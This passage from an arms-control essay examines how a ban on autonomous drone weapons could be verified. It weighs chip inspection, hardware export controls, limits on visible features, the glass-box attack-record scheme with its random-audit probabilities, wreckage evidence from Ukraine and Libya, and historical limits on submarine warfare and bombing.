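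But the inspector would have missed others. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, software for narrow tasks such as locking on to a target or guiding the last part of a flight needs little processing power. In *Ukranian Drones*, a reporter who spent 18 months visiting arms makers and front-line units describes autonomy software that often runs on off-the-shelf computers such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap board popular with hobbyists. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS explained in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that there is little reason to use anything better on a drone that flies only once.

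The technology also changed faster than a treaty could. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI guidance for the final approach had been unworkable on small, cheap drones only 13 months earlier. By the time of the report, Ukraine wanted it on at least half the drones it would buy that year, Bondar estimated. Mittelsteadt's concession about small drones therefore covers a large share of the weapons that matter. His reassurance that slow processors make weak weapons no longer holds, because a modest computer can help a cheap drone hit its target and armies use such drones in huge numbers.

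Chip inspection can also raise false alarms. Nvidia describes the Jetson Orin as a low-cost product for civilian robots and machine vision, according to *Американські мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (Izvestia Ukraine, 2026). *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that a search of Ukraine's official database of captured parts found Nvidia components in reconnaissance drones as well as attack drones. When Ukrainian specialists found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2026) said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. Even if AI is present, it may only steer the weapon towards a target that a person picked.

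Missing communications equipment can be better evidence of autonomy than a chip. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run AI but none of the communications equipment an operator would need. The drones' behaviour, which included choosing targets independently, also supported this conclusion. The V2U is the easy case Gubrud described in 2014, in which a vehicle has no link to an operator. A state that expected inspections could install a radio, which would make autonomy hard to verify again.

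### Restricting computing hardware

Scharre and Lamberth also consider restricting the supply of chips so that a state could not build the forbidden weapon. This could work if suppliers could control the chips and the weapon required them. Their example of successful control is from 2020, when the United States cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment used to make them. They think similar measures are conceivable for military AI if chip production stays concentrated, but they consider that highly uncertain. Export controls may also push a state to develop its own supply.

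Neither condition currently holds for small drones. Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian uncrewed systems and found that more than half came from companies based in the United States, despite sanctions and export controls. Most were ordinary commercial electronics. Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, yet Ukrainian investigators were still finding its modules in late 2026, according to Jackson. Shilov (*Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*, 2026) points out that export controls cover AI accelerators but not hardware that can run AI models locally. Governments could extend the controls, but they would have to try to track parts that civilian robots also use, and a drone maker could still use a Raspberry Pi.

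A limit on the large computer clusters used to train AI would be easier to monitor, but it would miss most of these weapons. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets and adapt open-source software for recognising images. Such a limit might have more effect on the coordinated swarms that worried Gubrud and Altmann, if those need much larger models.

### Limiting visible features

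The remaining way to check the weapon is by its physical features, without distinguishing autonomous from remotely operated versions. Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, endurance and payload. States that feared swarms of small drones attacking people could ban all small armed drones, including remotely operated ones. Under such a rule, a software update could not turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one.

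Cold War treaties took the same approach. Governments were mainly worried about nuclear warheads, but several treaties limited or banned whole classes of missiles, whatever they carried. A limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have let states keep some conventional ones, but inspectors would have found it harder to check. Few of these limits survive. Uppsala University (2026) notes that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019 and that New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. These precedents show that visible limits can make verification practical, though states may not keep them.

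Altmann's argument that too many states already own armed drones for a ban on them has probably become stronger since 2024, when he counted about 30 countries that develop or produce their own. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, according to CSIS, and Bondar reports that Russia aims to produce 130,000 large ones a year. A ban on autonomous weapons would require these states to give up a capability that most of them do not yet depend on, whereas a ban on armed drones would take away weapons they use every day.

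Small drones also lack the fixed features that show a larger drone is armed. CSIS describes how Ukrainian forces turn the same small drone into a bomber, a one-way attack weapon, a scout or a radio relay by changing what they attach to it. Soldiers could arm a warehouse full of drones soon after an inspector had found them unarmed, so the rule would have the weakness it was meant to avoid. Closing this gap would mean limiting unarmed drones too, including civilian ones. Limits on visible features are therefore more promising for large armed aircraft and vessels, which are harder to convert and hide, than for the small drones that Scharre and Lamberth chose as their example.

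## Checking the use: attack records, wreckage and rules of conduct

Inspectors who examine code and chips try to establish that a weapon cannot attack on its own. Under the use-based rule that Gubrud and Altmann prefer, a state would have to prove only that a person decided on a particular attack. A later software update could not invalidate that evidence, because the attack would already have happened. Altmann would write the ban itself as a duty to keep every attack by an uncrewed weapon under the meaningful control of an accountable person.

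### The glass-box scheme

The two physicists sketched the scheme in 2013, and Altmann restated it in 2024. It works in this order:

1. The control station records the attack, from just before the operator selects the target until just after the command to fire. The record includes what the operator saw on the screen, a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander.

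2. The weapon makes its own record of firing a gun or launching a missile, with the time.

3. The state keeps both records. Nobody outside sees them during the fighting, since live monitoring could hamper operations and give an enemy useful information.

4. A "glass box" at each end computes a hash of the record there and stores it with a time stamp. The name signals that, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are known to everyone. Right after the attack, the box at the control station sends its code over the radio link to the box on the weapon. Finding that code on the weapon later shows that the two were in contact.

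5. A treaty organisation collects the codes during inspections or over a secure channel.

6. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for the originals from some of the attacks. It hashes them and compares the results with the codes it holds. It also checks that the command came before the shot, since a weapon that fired first was not waiting for a person.

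A match proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, but not that the record was genuine when sealed. The camera on the operator's hands is the scheme's best safeguard against Ford's second computer, because if a program sent the command, there would be no hands to film. This safeguard was stronger in 2013, before software could generate convincing video. A cheating state would still have to produce footage that fitted the target on the screen before the glass box computed the hash. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically.

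He expects the equipment to cost little, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. The delay is a more serious drawback, because an audit held months afterwards would fail Nitze's test if a surprise attack decided the war in a week. The audit could still expose a pattern of cheating in a long war, or deter a government that expects to face consequences later.

### How many attacks to check

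In 2013 the organisation would have asked for records only when it had evidence of a violation. Altmann's later version adds random checks, and a made-up example illustrates how well they could work. Suppose that observers know of 1,000 attacks by a state's drones, that 20 of these were autonomous, and that the organisation checks 100 at random. The chance that the first attack it picks is not one of the 20 is 980/1,000. That leaves 999 attacks, of which 979 were under human control, so the chance for the second is 979/999, and so on for 100 picks:

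980/1,000 × 979/999 × … × 881/901 ≈ 0.12

The audit would include at least one of the 20 about 88% of the time, or about 99% of the time with 200 checks.

If the share of autonomous attacks stays the same, the size of the war hardly changes the chance that random checks will include one. If 2% of 100,000 attacks were autonomous, 100 checks would still include at least one about 87% of the time. But if only 20 of the 100,000 were autonomous, the chance would fall to about 2%. Random checks are therefore good at finding widespread cheating, which is more likely to be militarily significant, but would probably miss a few special operations.

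The example assumes that the auditors recognise every autonomous attack they check. If they recognised only half, the 88% would fall to about 64%. The example also assumes that the list of attacks is complete. A state that drew up the list itself could leave out the 20 autonomous attacks, and even a perfect audit of the other 980 would find nothing. The list must therefore come from attacks that others observed, including the side under attack. Altmann suggests collecting witness accounts and searching the internet for signs of violations, which could also help to build the list. In a war fought with millions of drones, the list would have large gaps, and an enemy might add attacks that never happened.

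### Attacks that leave no proper record

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors examine its glass box. A state could still build a second, unregistered fleet. An observed attack with no matching code would then be suspicious in itself, but only if investigators could tell whose drone it was. If both sides fly similar drones, or an armed group has them too, the state can deny the drone was its own.

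A one-way drone destroys its half of the evidence when it strikes. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This keeps the record but loses an independent check, because both hashes now come from equipment in the same place. It also requires a radio link that works until the last moments of the flight.

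In Ukraine the link often fails before then. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) reported that jamming had become ubiquitous at the front, and that Ukraine had introduced dozens of systems to overcome it, some installed in thousands of drones. The pilot locks the drone onto the image of a target, and the drone can keep flying towards it after losing contact with the pilot. A pilot with the call sign Mex said that without this guidance he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. According to the website Trench Art, this kind of guidance spread among short-range drones in 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing ones in 2026.

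A person chose Mex's target, so the attack would probably be lawful under a rule requiring a human decision. But if the link fails after the lock, the drone cannot send its last data, and the glass-box record will be incomplete. Treating every incomplete record as a violation would forbid a technique that both armies now use, but if jamming were accepted as an excuse, a cheating state could use it to explain the incomplete record of every autonomous attack.

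States could partly fix this by treating the lock as the decision to attack. The control station would seal the image of the chosen target and the operator's command before contact was lost, and an auditor could later compare the image with what the drone hit. This works less well the earlier the person's part ends. Mex told Hunder that his system has learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and that if he sets a point two or three kilometres away from a car during the approach, the drone will adjust to the car. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* that another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, can select a Russian truck or armoured vehicle independently, even without a connection to its pilot. Ukraine's stated policy is that a human must make any decision to strike. A witness on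 the road could not tell a Hornet that picked its own truck from one whose pilot had picked the truck before losing contact.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their communication links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The claim became public only in June 2026, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The article warns that such drones may leave no operator logs or video feeds to check.

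The scheme works better when an operator approves whatever the machine proposes. Unlike a checkpoint on the weapon, the glass-box record would preserve the one-second glance and what was on the screen. An auditor could find hundreds of such glances. Whether they break the treaty would depend on its standard of control, and Gubrud and Altmann proposed a strict one. Under theirs, the commander must have enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's recognition of the target, and must otherwise hold fire. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. States that already use software to find targets would probably resist the rule against relying on machine recognition, and without it an auditor would have to decide how many seconds of human attention are enough.

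### Evidence from wreckage

The glass-box scheme needs the attacker's cooperation, so Kallenborn proposes using evidence that the attacker cannot easily withhold. A drone that reacts much faster than a person could may be acting autonomously. Hundreds of drones that adapt together to events probably do not each have an operator, although drones following a preprogrammed route can look similar. Armies that use huge numbers of drones also lose many of them, and investigators can search the wreckage for flight logs, images and video.

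Kallenborn considers a drone's apparent inability to receive commands strong evidence that it operated autonomously. He thinks the presence of an AI chip is inconclusive, but that its absence would be strong evidence that the drone could not attack alone. A missing chip is weaker evidence now that autonomy software runs on cheap, ordinary computers. He also expects encryption and self-destruct devices to defeat some investigations, so he would combine the wreckage with other evidence, such as intercepted orders and what an army teaches its operators.

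The Molniya strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was a good test of these methods. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation, including what Ukrainian specialists found. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals. The one that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Some of the drones failed to explode, which left their Nvidia computers largely intact. The terrain images and code in the drone's computer were unencrypted, so the specialists could read them. The code showed what kinds of target the software had learned to recognise. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these reportedly included propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building near a petrol station and exploded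 there.

This is much better evidence than a chip alone, because the missing antenna, the radio silence and the code all support the same conclusion. However, it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. The investigators were also lucky that the computer was not encrypted, since a state that expected such an examination would encrypt it.

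Even if the facts were established, the two sides could disagree about how the rule applies. Russia could argue that a person had chosen the petrol station as the target and that the software had only looked for a tank there. Under the GGE's description of an autonomous weapon, the case would depend partly on whether a petrol station is a specific enough target.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Libyan case has produced much less evidence. In March 2020 forces of Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive near Tripoli against troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A year later a UN panel of experts wrote that retreating troops and supply convoys had been "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" and other munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity".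 *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reprints the passage.

The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not write that a drone had killed anyone without human supervision. The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon made which attack, and a weapon that does not require a link may still have had one at the time. A Verge article that Rešlová includes quotes two experts who read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody necessarily knew whether it had. He added that the fighting also involved missiles and howitzers, which makes it hard to attribute deaths to any one weapon.

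TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then the head of Turkey's defence industries, as saying that Turkish forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order and that a human also controls the flight to the target. The manufacturer, STM, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Demir's assurance covers Turkey's own forces, but the panel was describing an offensive by Libyan forces with Turkish support. His answer does not establish who operated the drones or which mode they selected.

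Kallenborn's strongest indicator would not help here. A person can fly the Kargu-2 by remote control, so an intact one would contain a receiver whichever mode it had used. Examining its software would only confirm a capability that Demir already conceded. Only a flight log, an intercepted signal or the operator's own record could show what happened in a particular attack. It therefore remains unknown whether any Kargu-2 chose a target in Libya, and whether anyone died as a result. Wreckage is more useful as evidence about weapons that can only act alone, such as the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia, than about drones with both modes, which are the ones that make a ban hard to verify.

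### Rules on visible conduct

Some limits on use concern facts that investigators can see. In 2021 the Red Cross proposed forbidding autonomous attacks on people, and restricting other autonomous attacks by type of target, duration, area and the presence of civilians. Investigators can often establish what a drone hit and whether civilians lived nearby. They cannot tell from the damage how long it had been searching or whether a supervisor could have stopped it. If the limits apply only to autonomous weapons, investigators must also prove that the weapon was autonomous to establish a violation.

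In the Lieber Institute article, the international lawyer Hitoshi Nasu avoids this difficulty by rejecting the distinction. He argues that the laws of war do not require human judgement at the moment of attack, provided that commanders confine the weapon to conditions in which it can obey the law. Investigators would then ask whether an attack was lawful, as they do with any other weapon. This is simpler to verify, but it gives up the human decision in each attack that supporters of a ban want.

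Scharre and Lamberth suggest regulating how a system behaves, regardless of its code, and give the example of rules for how autonomous vessels should act near other ships. States might also agree on how armed systems should signal before they escalate. A rule could require an armed uncrewed vessel to keep a fixed distance from foreign warships and to give a visible warning before firing. A warship's crew could check compliance with radar and cameras, without needing to know whether a program or a distant operator was steering the vessel.

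Following such a rule cannot show that a vessel lacks a function. A vessel that has kept its distance for a year may contain a program that nobody has yet activated, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that a software update could change its behaviour quickly. They add that the approach fails where outsiders cannot see the behaviour, as with AI in nuclear command. Good conduct in peacetime is therefore weak evidence of how a vessel will behave when a war begins. The rules would do little to verify a ban on autonomy, but they are more useful for preventing an accidental clash, because every encounter at sea tests them and each navy benefits if the other's vessels are predictable.

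### How earlier limits on use fared

Scharre and Lamberth's history of arms control gives reason to doubt that a rule permitting a weapon but restricting its use would work. They find that complete bans, such as those on blinding lasers and exploding bullets, have largely held, whereas rules that allowed submarines and bombers in some circumstances failed in wartime.

Under the law of the sea before 1914, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and provide for the crew's safety. German submarines obeyed at first. But a submarine on the surface was easy to ram or shell, and had no room for another ship's crew. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. Germany alternated between attacks and restraint, then abandoned the limits in early 1917. Governments reaffirmed the rule in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in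 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to follow the rule, but he relaxed the order within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Limits on bombing failed partly by accident. Germany and Britain both tried at first to avoid bombing each other's civilians. In August 1940 German crews who had lost their way at night bombed central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz. Yet neither side used poison gas on the other's cities. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the difference mainly to the simplicity of the rule "no gas", which left nothing to interpret. Governments could also keep gas in central stores, whereas crews in the air made the decisions about bombing.

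The comparison may exaggerate the value of a complete ban. Scharre and Lamberth themselves say that many successful bans covered weapons that were not very effective, so some may have held because armies had little use for them. They suggest that a total ban on submarines might have worked, but it was never tried because France and others rejected Britain's proposal for one at the Washington conference of 1921–22. A ban on autonomous weapons would also be less simple than "no gas", since Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells.

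A rule that a person must decide every attack is simpler than the old rules on bombing, because it does not vary with the place or the target. In other respects it resembles the failed limits. The autonomous setting would be in drones at the front rather than in a central store, and a junior operator could select it. Obeying the rule could also make the weapon less effective. A drone that must wait for a human command may be useless once the enemy jams its link, much as a submarine lost its protection when it surfaced to give a warning.

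Better verification would not remove that pressure. Governments in both world wars could see that submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning, and the limits on submarine warfare failed anyway. A rule requiring a human decision would be more likely to hold if it allowed a drone to attack a target that a person had locked before losing contact, because armies could then obey it under jamming. But the record of the lock would have to be good enough to show that a person, rather than the drone, had chosen the target.
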